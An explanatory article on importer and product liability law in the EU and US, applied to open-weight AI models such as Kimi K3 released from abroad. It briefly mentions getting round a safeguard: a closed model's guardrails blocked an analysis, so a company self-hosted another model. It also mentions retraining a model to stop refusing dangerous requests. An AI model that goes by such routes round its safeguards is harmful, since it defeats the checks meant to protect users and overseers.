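# Importer liability and open-weight AI models released abroad

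## What is importer liability, and why consider it for AI models?

Importer liability is a firm's legal responsibility for a foreign maker's product that it brings into a country and puts on the market there. It matters most when the product is dangerous and the maker is beyond the reach of local courts and regulators, since the importer can still be held responsible. Some of the most capable AI models now raise a similar problem because developers abroad release them as files that anyone can download.

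### The release of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced a large language model called Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job, and anyone who has all of them and the code to run them has the model. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, meaning that they hold the weights on servers they control and sell access. On 27 July, Moonshot made K3 an open-weight model by putting all its weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Developers anywhere, including in the United States, could then copy, modify and redistribute it (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

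Moonshot is the developer, the counterpart of a manufacturer. Other companies may stand between the developer and the user. A host runs the model on its own or rented servers and sells access to it. On the day K3 was released, the programmer Willison (2026) counted seven hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them charging the same as Moonshot. Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because its computers could not keep up with demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. An integrator builds the model into another product, such as a program that drafts replies for an insurer's complaints desk. The insurer's customers may never learn which model the program uses.

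Users can also do without any of these firms by self-hosting, which means downloading the weights and running them on hardware they own or rent. The download page for K3's successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the few commands that start the model on a private server, though finding a big enough server is harder. In 2026, Hugging Face self-hosted a model to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's systems. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), an opinion piece, recounts that the guardrails of a closed American model had blocked the analysis, so the company ran GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines without buying access from anyone.

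American and European firms can thus run K3 without Moonshot's help, while their regulators have little power over the company. A court in Ohio or Munich can order Moonshot to pay damages, but collecting the money requires assets in the court's territory or the cooperation of a Chinese court. Foreign authorities do have some leverage, because Moonshot sells access to its models through its own service and they could threaten that business. But the threat would not affect copies of K3 that others have already downloaded, which Moonshot cannot recall.

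All this matters more because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the lag in hacking ability was longer, at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). It also found that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

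### A charger from an untraceable factory

Importer liability is easiest to understand with a cheap product. Suppose a wholesaler in Rotterdam orders 5,000 phone chargers from a factory that can be traced only to an email address and a bank account. One charger overheats and sets fire to a kitchen. The family would struggle to find the factory to sue it, and a safety inspector who ordered it to stop would struggle to enforce the order.

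So the law holds the wholesaler responsible. It has an address that inspectors can visit, and it is solvent, or at least has stock and money that a court can seize. It also chose to buy the chargers without asking for a test report, and it expected to profit from that choice.

An importer can "answer" for a product in two ways. First, it has duties that a regulator enforces. The wholesaler must check that the charger meets the safety rules, keep the papers that prove it, label the product, report dangers, and withdraw or recall bad stock. Breaching these duties can bring a penalty even if no charger ever catches fire. Second, it can face civil liability, meaning the damages that the wholesaler may owe the family for the kitchen. Civil liability arises only once somebody has suffered harm, and under some rules it falls even on an importer that made every check. People use "importer liability"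 for both, and arguments about it often go wrong because the speakers mean different things.

The distinction matters somewhat for AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that tort law, under which victims sue for harm, governs AI development by default in the United States because so little regulation applies beforehand. Ramakrishnan defends tort law's role but thinks that relying on it alone is in some respects perverse. A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to look hard for dangers, or not to disclose those it finds, and society depends heavily on developers to find them. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts making sure that developers investigate. The argument concerns developers, but it seems to apply to hosts too. A host that worried only about damages might well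 choose to know as little as possible about the model, and a duty to test would remove that option.

### Why penalise someone other than the wrongdoer

The wholesaler will object that it did not build the charger. The fact that it profited partly answers this objection. A better answer is based on incentives, and most of that argument appears in two articles from 1986.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses injurers who cannot pay in full for the harm they do. A firm with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that leaves it liable for $100,000 exactly as it would treat one that leaves it liable for $30,000, because it can lose only what it has. In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), and an accident causes a loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.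 A risk-neutral firm that is liable for any harm it causes, but whose assets *y* are smaller than *L*, will instead minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, and so will take too little care.

Suppose a precaution costs $5,000 and cuts the chance of the $100,000 accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. It prevents $8,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But it reduces the expected loss of the firm with $30,000 by only $2,400, so that firm will not buy it. Shavell proves that below some level of assets an injurer takes no care. Limited assets also distort the earlier decision whether to enter a risky business. He gives the example of an electric utility worth $100 million, which may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, because the utility can lose no more than $100 million.

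A negligence rule eases the problem because a careful firm owes nothing. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm, careful or not, so care only makes payment less likely. With the numbers above, a firm with $60,000 would buy the precaution under negligence, because doing so would save it an expected payment of $6,000. It would skip the precaution under strict liability, because the expected saving would be only $4,800. The firm with $30,000 would skip it under both rules.

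Moonshot does not look much like this firm. The main question is whether a foreign victim could collect from it, not whether it has money. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose distinguishing two terms that earlier writers used as synonyms: a "judgment-proof" defendant cannot pay, while a "disappearing" defendant escapes the law. A developer abroad mostly disappears in this sense, even when its address is public. This affects its incentives much as being unable to pay would. If a victim has a one-in-fifty chance of collecting, the developer's expected liability for a $100,000 loss is $2,000.

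The remedies differ, however. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied rules that make firms hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance before they may take part in a risky activity. Such rules suit domestic firms with few assets, but they can shut out small firms whose activity would have been worthwhile. Compulsory insurance can also weaken the motive to take care if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are. A rich developer abroad can ignore these rules unless someone in the importing country can keep its product out until it complies.

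Importer liability makes the importer answer for harm caused by a foreign manufacturer's product. One remedy in Shavell's 1986 article is to extend liability from the injurer to parties connected with it, such as its employer or parent company. The extra party must have assets at stake and be able to control what the injurer does. An importer with enough assets meets the first condition. It meets the second only loosely, because a wholesaler does not run the factory. But it can refuse to buy, and a factory that loses enough orders has a reason to fix a faulty charger.

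Shavell also considers direct safety regulation, and importer duties are one form of it. Such regulation works even on a firm with no assets to lose in court, provided the firm must take the required steps before it starts. But it is only as good as the authority's knowledge of which steps to require. And a firm that follows the rules does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it may do too much of the risky activity. This is a decent argument for using duties and damages together.

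*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. Accountants and lawyers who are held liable for their clients' frauds are a familiar example of third-party liability. An auditor can hold up a sale of shares by refusing to sign the accounts, without having to prove anything in court. The Rotterdam wholesaler has the same sort of power, because the chargers stay in the factory unless it orders them. Kraakman writes that in most settings this kind of liability supplements efforts to deter the wrongdoer directly, and that it raises the same questions of practicality and cost as any other way of enforcing the law.

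*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that penalising gatekeepers is justified only where, combined with direct liability, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that showing this depends on many complicated conditions. The paper concerns corporate wrongdoing, where prosecutors can already pursue the company and its managers. Direct liability achieves so little against a foreign developer that importer liability could more easily improve on it. Importer liability could still do more harm than good, however, if the checks cost more than the harm they prevent or if they drive useful products away.

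### Four conditions for success

Kraakman's definition implies that a penalty can make a third party block misconduct only if the penalty reaches that party, the party can recognise the misconduct, and its refusal to cooperate affects whether the misconduct happens. For an importer, this means four conditions must hold.

1. *The importer can be found and reached.* There has to be an identifiable firm inside the jurisdiction with something to lose. A shell company that lands one container of chargers and then dissolves has an address for a month or two and no assets, which puts the regulator back where it started.

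2. *The importer can detect the danger.* The wholesaler can send a few chargers to a laboratory, which will find the overheating by plugging them in, and the rest of the batch will probably behave like the sample. Where no affordable test exists, a penalty turns into a tax on importing, or a reason to stop importing altogether.

3. *The importer can prevent the harm or stop the supply.* It can cancel the order, demand a better fuse, or recall what it has sold. Knowing about a danger is of little use to a firm that can do nothing about it.

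4. *Users cannot easily go round the importer.* If shoppers can order the same charger straight from the factory's website, the wholesaler's diligence protects only those who happen to buy from the wholesaler.

The conditions depend on each other. Even a rich, expert and conscientious importer achieves little by refusing to supply a product if the customer can get it elsewhere. A rule can still work when some buyers bypass the importer. If nine in ten chargers come through wholesalers, the rule covers nine in ten, which is a respectable result because people who buy direct from the factory are not trying to start fires. With AI models, some of the harm is deliberate. A person who wants a model for breaking into other people's computers will choose the route with the fewest checks, so even if hosts serve a very high share of ordinary users, that figure is a poor guide to the share of attackers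 they serve.

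## What must an importer do under product safety law?

Most of the Rotterdam wholesaler's duties come from two EU regulations. The General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988*, has applied since 13 December 2024 and covers consumer goods in general, with exceptions such as food and medicines. The Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, sets out the powers of product inspectors and customs officers. For many products, it also requires a firm inside the EU to deal with these officials.

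The US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 defines a "manufacturer" as anyone who makes or imports a consumer product, so an American importer has all the duties of the maker. EU law gives importers a separate list of duties, much of which consists of checking what the maker did.

### Before the sale in the EU

Under the general regulation, an importer is a person or firm established in the EU that places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. Placing a product on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. A tourist who brings a lamp home is not an importer. A shop that buys its lamps from a wholesaler in another EU country is a distributor, with lighter duties.

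Article 11 lists the importer's duties. A firm that imports folding chairs, for example, must ensure that the chair is safe before selling the first one. A chair is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk, or only the minimal risks that go with such a product and are acceptable under a high level of protection. A chair that meets an officially listed European standard is presumed safe for the risks that the standard covers, but the authorities can still act if they have evidence that it is dangerous.

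The importer must also ensure that the manufacturer has analysed the risks and written technical documentation, that each chair has a type, batch or serial number, and that the manufacturer's name and addresses appear on the chair or its packaging. The importer must add its own name and addresses, supply instructions in a language that buyers understand, and keep a copy of the documentation for ten years in case an inspector asks for it. If it has reason to believe that the chair is unsafe, or that the paperwork or markings are missing, it may not sell the chair until the problem is fixed. If the chair is dangerous, the importer must also alert the manufacturer and the authorities through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway.

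The importer must check that consumers have a public phone number, email address or web page for reporting problems, and must set one up if the manufacturer has not. It must investigate safety complaints, record them in a register and tell the manufacturer and distributors what it found. Complaints matter because the importer's duty to recall depends on what it knows. It must act when it has information that gives it reason to believe a product is dangerous. Without a complaints line, an importer could stay ignorant and do nothing, a temptation Ramakrishnan also sees in developers who fear lawsuits.

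An importer that sells the chairs under its own brand legally becomes the manufacturer and must do the risk analysis itself. The same applies to a firm that changes a product in a way that was not foreseen in the original analysis and that makes it more dangerous.

Many products, including chargers, have their own EU safety laws. *Regulation 2023/988/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes the general regulation as a "safety net" beneath these laws. For a charger that plugs into the wall, the importer's duties come from the Low Voltage Directive instead of Article 11. The duties are much the same, with two notable differences. The importer must check that the manufacturer has assessed the charger against the directive and put the CE mark on it, which declares that the product meets EU rules. It must also test samples where the risks make that appropriate, which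 Article 11 does not expressly require. The general regulation's rules on online offers, accidents and recalls also apply to chargers.

### The responsible person

Other firms besides the importer can stand in for a foreign manufacturer. Under Article 4 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, nobody may place a charger on the EU market unless a firm in the EU has taken on certain tasks for it. A manufacturer based in the EU can do these tasks itself. Otherwise, the importer or an authorised representative whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing can do them. If there is no such firm, the tasks fall to any fulfilment service provider in the EU that handles the goods. This is a business that offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching for goods it does not own. Article 16 of the General Product Safety Regulation extends the requirement to other consumer goods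 and calls the firm that does the tasks the responsible person.

The responsible person must check that the manufacturer has drawn up the required papers and give them to inspectors on request. It must also report risks and cooperate with the authorities, including by making sure that someone fixes any product that breaks the rules. Its name and address must be on the product, the packaging, the parcel or a document inside. For goods under the general regulation, it must also check regularly, where the risks justify it, that the product still matches its documentation, and be able to prove that it did.

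These are largely the tasks of a contact point. Unlike an importer, an authorised representative does not have to ensure that the product is safe before the first sale. The Market Surveillance Regulation requires representatives to have "the appropriate means" for their work, but a small office that keeps records can do most of it. So when the responsible person is a representative rather than an importer, the EU may have little more than a contact address, instead of a firm that bought the goods and had to satisfy itself that they were safe.

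### Certificates and hazard reports in the United States

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces the American act. It has safety rules for only some products, such as cots and bicycle helmets. Where a rule applies, the importer must certify that the product complies. Foley & Lardner's *CPSC eFiling Begins July 2026*, a law firm's guide, describes two certificates, the Children's Product Certificate and the General Certificate of Conformity for other products. An importer can base a general certificate on its own testing programme or on tests by others, but a children's certificate requires tests by a laboratory that the commission accepts.

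Importers used to keep these certificates and produce them when asked. Since 8 July 2026 they have had to send the data electronically to US customs when the goods enter the country (CPSC, 2026). The requirement applies from 8 January 2027 to goods that pass through foreign trade zones, which are sites inside the country where importers can hold goods before formally entering them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Electronic Filing of Compliance Certificate Data Mandated* lists the contents of a filing: the product, the party certifying it, the rules it meets, when and where it was made, when and where it was last tested, and who holds the test records. An importer that regularly brings in the same product can enter its certificate once in the CPSC's Product Registry and give a reference number with each later shipment.

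The commission's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said that the system creates no new testing duties. Officials now get the certificate data before the goods reach shops, so they can pick out suspicious shipments, such as toys last tested years before they were made. A competent forger can presumably still enter convincing false data, which officials would discover only by inspecting and testing the goods.

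The duty to report hazards is wider than the duty to certify, because it covers consumer products for which no rule exists. Section 15(b) of the act applies to manufacturers (and so to importers), distributors and retailers. A firm must tell the commission immediately when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The commission's regulations define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A firm that is unsure may investigate first, but normally for no more than ten working days.

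In the United States, an importer that knowingly breaks these duties can face civil penalties of up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, limits that took effect in January 2022. Each unit sold can count as a separate violation, so even a small shipment can reach the upper limit. EU member states set their own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". In both systems, damages for victims are separate from these penalties.

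### What an importer can take on trust

Neither system makes the importer repeat all the manufacturer's work. An EU importer of chairs need not write its own risk analysis, and it may use the factory's test results. But it must ensure that the chair is safe, so good test results are not enough if the chair collapses. An authority may well penalize the importer less, though, if it had asked for the results. The importer must also verify anything it can see for itself, such as the batch number, the addresses, the instructions and the existence of the documentation.

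Under American law, an importer can base its certificate on someone else's tests if it takes due care, but it still issues the certificate and is responsible for it. The Consumer Product Safety Act defines "knowingly" to include what a reasonable person would have known after taking due care to check whether other people's statements were true. An importer that accepted a factory's word on something it could easily have checked may therefore have broken the law "knowingly".

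A shop further down the chain has more legal protection than the importer. A shop that holds a valid certificate breaks the ban on selling non-compliant goods only if it knows that the product fails the rule. The law therefore lets the shop rely on the importer much more than the importer can rely on the factory. This makes sense because the importer chose the factory and may be the only party in the country that has dealt with it.

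### When the consumer buys direct from abroad

Suppose a woman in Lyon orders a charger from a website in Shenzhen, and it arrives by post. EU product law applies to the sale, because an online offer aimed at EU consumers counts as making the product available there. But the sale has no importer, since the buyer is not acting in the course of business and the seller is not established in the EU. The seller should have an authorised representative. If it has none and ships from China, no fulfilment service provider is responsible instead, because the definition excludes postal and parcel companies. The seller in Shenzhen has then made an unlawful sale.

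Customs can still stop a parcel that lacks the responsible person's name. If the woman used an online marketplace, national inspectors can order it to remove the listing or add a warning within two working days. Marketplaces must also design their listings to show who the responsible person is, deal with safety notices within three working days, and suspend traders that frequently offer illegal products. They do not have the importer's duty to ensure that the product is safe. The consumer organisation BEUC points out in its *Checklist EU Product Act* (2026) that marketplaces are not "economic operators" in product law, and wants them to be classed as such so that someone in the EU is always liable.

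EU customs law has started to move that way. The new Union Customs Code, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (2026), dates from September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter customs rules with new fees and oversight* (2026), it treats platforms and sellers as the importers when goods go straight from abroad to EU customers. They must supply customs data, pay the charges, ensure that the goods comply with EU law, and have an establishment or a trusted representative in the EU. Serious breaches can bring fines of up to 6 per cent of the previous year's import value, as The Brussels Times' *EU targets non-EU platforms with strict customs reforms and penalties overhaul* (2026) reported. A European Commission statement carried by the Cyprus News Agency called this a major improvement on the old system, which made individual consumers responsible, although someone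 like the woman in Lyon had no way to meet these duties.

The central data hub on which the EU customs reform relies will open for e-commerce goods by 1 July 2028 and for all goods by 1 March 2034, according to VATupdate's *Commission welcomes historic agreement to reform EU Customs Union* (2026). Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was also drafting a separate law on illegal imports, which would include liability for online marketplaces.

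In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's electronic filing rule has no exemption for small parcels. For goods sent by post, someone has to enter the certificate data in the registry before the parcel arrives, according to Product Law Perspective's *New CPSC eFiling Requirement* (2026). The commission does not normally treat a person who buys for her own use as the importer, so the filing depends on the foreign seller or its agent. In July 2024 the commission also ruled that Amazon was a distributor of goods it stored and shipped for outside sellers, and therefore had recall duties for them. Amazon challenged the ruling in court in 2025.

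### One batch of chargers, from arrival to recall

Suppose the 5,000 chargers each have a wall plug and a built-in lithium battery, and some overheat because of bad cells. The factory sends one batch to the wholesaler in Rotterdam and an identical batch to a wholesaler in Newark, New Jersey.

The Rotterdam wholesaler needs the factory's declaration that the chargers meet EU law, access to the technical file, the CE mark, batch numbers, and both firms' names and addresses on the goods or packaging. The factory may have written the declaration without an outside laboratory, which the Low Voltage Directive allows. Dutch customs then check some shipments, chosen by risk. An officer who finds missing papers, a misleading CE mark or no address for a responsible firm must suspend the release and tell the market surveillance authority. That authority has four working days to ask customs to keep holding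 the goods. If it does not, the chargers go through once the other formalities are complete, though their release is not proof that they comply. If the authority finds a serious risk, it must require customs to refuse them. Customs may also destroy the batch at the expense of whoever declared it to customs.

In Newark, the wholesaler would normally have no certificate to file, because the United States has relied on voluntary standards for power banks, such as UL 2056. Officials could still refuse a shipment they found to have a seriously dangerous defect, but they would have to pick it out without the help of a filing.

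Both batches reach the shops. Within a month some customers report scorched worktops, and a man in Utrecht burns his hand badly. The Rotterdam wholesaler must investigate. Because the factory is outside the EU, the wholesaler, as the responsible firm, must also make sure the Dutch authorities are told about the burn without undue delay. The accident rule covers deaths and serious harm to people's health and safety, so a scorched worktop alone probably does not trigger it. But several scorched worktops are good reason to believe the charger is dangerous, which triggers the duty to act and inform the authorities even if nobody has been hurt. A shop that realises the charger is dangerous must stop selling it and tell the wholesaler or the factory.

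The Newark wholesaler has received similar complaints. It has up to ten working days to have a few chargers tested, but must report to the commission within 24 hours of learning enough to suspect a reportable defect. A retailer with the same information must also report, unless it knows the commission already has the facts.

The Rotterdam wholesaler must then stop supplying the chargers, pull back stock that the shops have not sold (a withdrawal) and recover the chargers that consumers already have (a recall). It cannot wait for the factory to agree. Shops and marketplaces that know who bought a charger must contact those people directly. A notice must also appear wherever it is likely to reach everyone else, with the headline "Product safety recall", a picture, the batch number and a plain description of the hazard. It may not use words that play down the danger, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary".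 The wholesaler must normally offer consumers a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, and must pay for the return.

The American wholesaler will most likely agree on a recall with the commission's staff and offer a repair, a replacement or a refund. Under the commission's fast-track programme, a firm that is ready to start within 20 working days avoids a preliminary finding by the staff that its product is hazardous. If the wholesaler refuses, the commission can order a recall only after a hearing, which can take years. Once a recall is in place, federal law forbids anyone to sell the recalled chargers, so a discount shop cannot resell leftover stock.

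As the manufacturer, the factory has its own duties under EU law, but no inspector has been able to visit it. Whether it fixes the cells depends on whether the two wholesalers, or others like them, stop ordering.

### What the duties presuppose

These rules assume a physical consignment. Customs can hold the chargers because somebody has to declare them and because they sit in a container while inspectors decide. The responsible firm's address goes on the box. When a server in Frankfurt downloads model weights, nobody declares them, and customs officers have no opportunity to hold them for four working days.

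An importer also needs a standard to test a product against. A laboratory can test a charger because a standard sets how hot its casing may get. Without a standard, EU inspectors turn to looser measures, such as the state of the art, codes of good practice and what consumers can reasonably expect, and the importer has to guess how they will weigh them. The American certificate is required only where a rule applies, so the Newark wholesaler, who had no rule to certify against, filed nothing.

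A batch number lets the wholesaler recall 5,000 chargers instead of every charger the factory has made. Sales records show which shops the wholesaler supplied. For goods like the folding chairs, the general regulation requires firms to be able to name their suppliers and business customers for six years. Batches also make sample tests worthwhile. Sample testing is easier for a model than for a charger because every copy of the same file is identical, but this no longer holds once someone modifies a copy and passes it on under another name.

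A recall depends on owners returning the product. Many recalled chargers are never returned, but each one that is returned is one fewer in use, and an owner who has read the notice has a good reason to return it. Returning a model file does not take it out of use, because the person who returns it can keep a copy. Someone who downloaded the model for its dangerous ability will also not want to give it up.

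## Who pays when the maker cannot be sued?

A recall removes dangerous chargers from people's homes, but it does not compensate the man in Utrecht who burned his hand. To recover his medical bills and lost wages he has to bring a civil claim, and he cannot sue the factory. A 1985 EU directive made importers liable to people in his position. American law often lets a victim claim from the importer too, though in many states this depends on whether he could have sued the maker.

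### The chain of liable firms in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces the 1985 directive for products that firms place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording set the date as 9 December, which left products placed on the market that day under neither directive until a correction in May 2026. Both directives impose strict liability, so the victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness.

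Under Article 8, liability starts with the manufacturer, which includes a firm that puts its own name on a product somebody else made. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside it. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer and the authorised representative. If the EU has neither, the fulfilment service provider that stored and dispatched the goods is liable. Where several firms are liable, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them, so the man in Utrecht can sue the Rotterdam wholesaler for everything and leave it to seek repayment from the factory.

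A shop is liable only if the victim cannot identify any of these firms in the EU, asks the shop to name one (or to name its own supplier), and gets no answer within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace, but only if the listing would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace, or a trader it controls, was the supplier.

The 1985 directive already covered manufacturers, importers and, where nobody could identify the producer, suppliers. The new directive adds authorised representatives, fulfilment providers and online marketplaces. The safety rules require a representative to do little more than keep documents and answer inquiries, yet it is now liable for the same damages as the manufacturer. A careful representative will demand insurance or an indemnity before signing. A small one with few assets may not bother, in which case Shavell's judgment-proof problem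 recurs with the representative.

The new rules do not ensure that a victim can always claim from a firm in the EU, although EUbusiness reports that they do. The woman in Lyon who ordered her charger directly from Shenzhen has no importer to sue and may have no representative or fulfilment provider either. Her claim against the marketplace depends on how the listing looked. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such victims but does not require them to.

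EU states must put the directive into effect through national laws, and many are late. In August 2026 the law firm Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, with drafts in twelve more states and no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Where a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. The victim can still rely on the old rules, which include importer liability.

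### What the victim proves and what the importer can plead

A wholesaler that tested samples and collected every certificate still pays if the charger was defective. It avoids liability if it proves that it did not place the product on the market, that the defect probably arose after the product was on the market, that complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, or that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For this last defence, known as the development risk defence, the wholesaler's own ignorance is not enough. States that already exclude this defence may continue to do so, as Finland will. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of products and show that it is proportionate and in the public interest.

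These defences might contain a loophole for foreign makers. The directive excuses a manufacturer that did not place the product on the market, and "the market" means the EU market. A factory in Shenzhen could argue that it sold the chargers in China and that the wholesaler brought them to Europe. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), uses a different word, roughly "put into circulation", to prevent this argument. Other states may copy the directive's wording and leave the argument open. A developer that uploads weights to an American website could try the same argument.

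The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. Once a claim looks plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and does not require claimants to explain how an AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

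A European firm that uses a foreign open-weight model has to disclose only the evidence it has, and it has no records of how the developer trained the model. A court could hardly penalise the firm for failing to produce them, but it might well decide that their absence makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant would then only have to show that a defect was likely.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the victim does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Only people can claim, not companies. Purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not count by themselves, although other laws may cover them. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses.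 If the insurer's complaints program described earlier wrongly rejects a claim, the customer will have to rely on another law.

Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether existing EU rules are enough. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In an October 2026 debate, Socialists and Greens wanted liability rules for AI back, while the centre-right Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

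### Software, open source and the firm that builds it in

Under the 1985 directive, lawyers argued over whether software was a product if it did not come on a disc or inside a device. The new directive counts software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the preamble gives AI systems as an example. The preamble does not mention models, and it excludes mere information and source code, so a developer could argue that a bare file of weights is not a product. That argument would not help a firm that builds the weights into a product, because under the directive any item, tangible or not, can be a component.

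The directive has an exemption for free and open-source software, which applies only if the developer does not write or supply it as part of a business. The preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, change and redistribute it. Not every open-weight model qualifies. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4 per cent of the top 500 models have permissive open-source licences, a figure that excludes partly restrictive ones such as modified versions of the MIT licence. It is also unclear what counts as a model's "source code", since developers often publish the weights without the training data or the code that produced them.

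A commercial developer's business activity is a bigger obstacle to claiming the exemption than its licence. A free product can still be part of a commercial activity, and a firm that puts software on an open repository in the course of business is supplying the market. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting open models, takes the view that the directive applies fully when developers distribute open weights as part of a commercial offering. Moonshot sells subscriptions to the models it gives away, so it would struggle to claim the exemption. A university that published a model for research would have a much better case.

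Suppose a company in Munich launches an app in January 2027 that controls home heating. The company runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers, with its own instructions and under its own brand. During a hard frost, the model misreads a cottage owner's message and switches off the heating. The pipes burst, and the repairs cost €30,000.

The Munich company is the app's manufacturer and chose to integrate the model, so it is liable for damage caused by a defect in either the model or its own code. It cannot object that it is merely an importer or that it never saw the training data. If Moonshot supplied the model commercially, Moonshot is also liable as the maker of a defective component. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* gives the similar case of a car whose AI component causes it to hit someone. If Moonshot had released the model outside any commercial activity,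 only the Munich company would be liable.

The company's defences are weak. Because it can update the app, the app remains under its control, so it cannot escape liability by arguing that a software defect arose after launch. To use the development risk defence, it would have to prove that nobody could have found the fault, which would be hard because a few hundred test messages might have revealed it. After paying, it has a right to recover from Moonshot under national law, but collecting would be as hard for it as for the cottage owner. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability. Under the directive, such a term cannot defeat the victim's claim, but it may defeat the company's claim against Moonshot.

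The outcome is less certain if the app only gives advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The ruling may not apply to a chatbot, which is software, but the chatbot's maker will almost certainly cite it.

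As under the safety rules, a firm becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, making it more dangerous in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and then supplies it commercially. Retraining a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests would probably qualify. The firm can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part its modification did not affect. This is easy to imagine for a repaired washing machine, but retraining can change weights throughout a model, so there may be no unaffected part.

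### When a host only runs the model

The liability of a pure host is unclear. If a company in Frankfurt downloads K3.1 Pro, changes nothing, and sells access to it under Moonshot's name, whether the company is liable for a defect in the model depends on how the law classifies the company.

A company that hosts Moonshot's model might be a manufacturer, because it produces an online service and software that customers use online is a product. It would be more likely to count as one if it sold the model under its own brand. The host might instead be the importer, if it was the first to supply the model commercially in the EU. But if Moonshot's upload to Hugging Face had already placed the model on the EU market, the host would be only a distributor. A distributor can usually avoid liability by naming a liable firm in the EU. Naming Moonshot would not be enough, because Moonshot is in Beijing.

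The host's best argument is that it provides only computing and the directive does not cover services as such, but this fails where the host's service is part of someone else's product. If the Munich company rented access from the Frankfurt host instead of running the model itself, the service would be a component of the heating app. According to the explanatory notes to the German bill, a provider is liable in that situation as long as the app's manufacturer connected the service or agreed to the connection.

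Under the open-source exemption, software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity is not on the market, according to the European Parliament and Council. The first company to sell access to it could then be the one that places it on the market, so a host might face more liability for a university's model than for Moonshot's. The preamble deals with firms that build free software into a product but does not mention a host that sells it unchanged, and no court has yet had the chance to decide whether such a host is liable.

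### Sellers in American courts

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Most states hold anyone in the business of selling a product, including importers, wholesalers and shops, strictly liable if a defect injures someone. They based this rule on section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1965.
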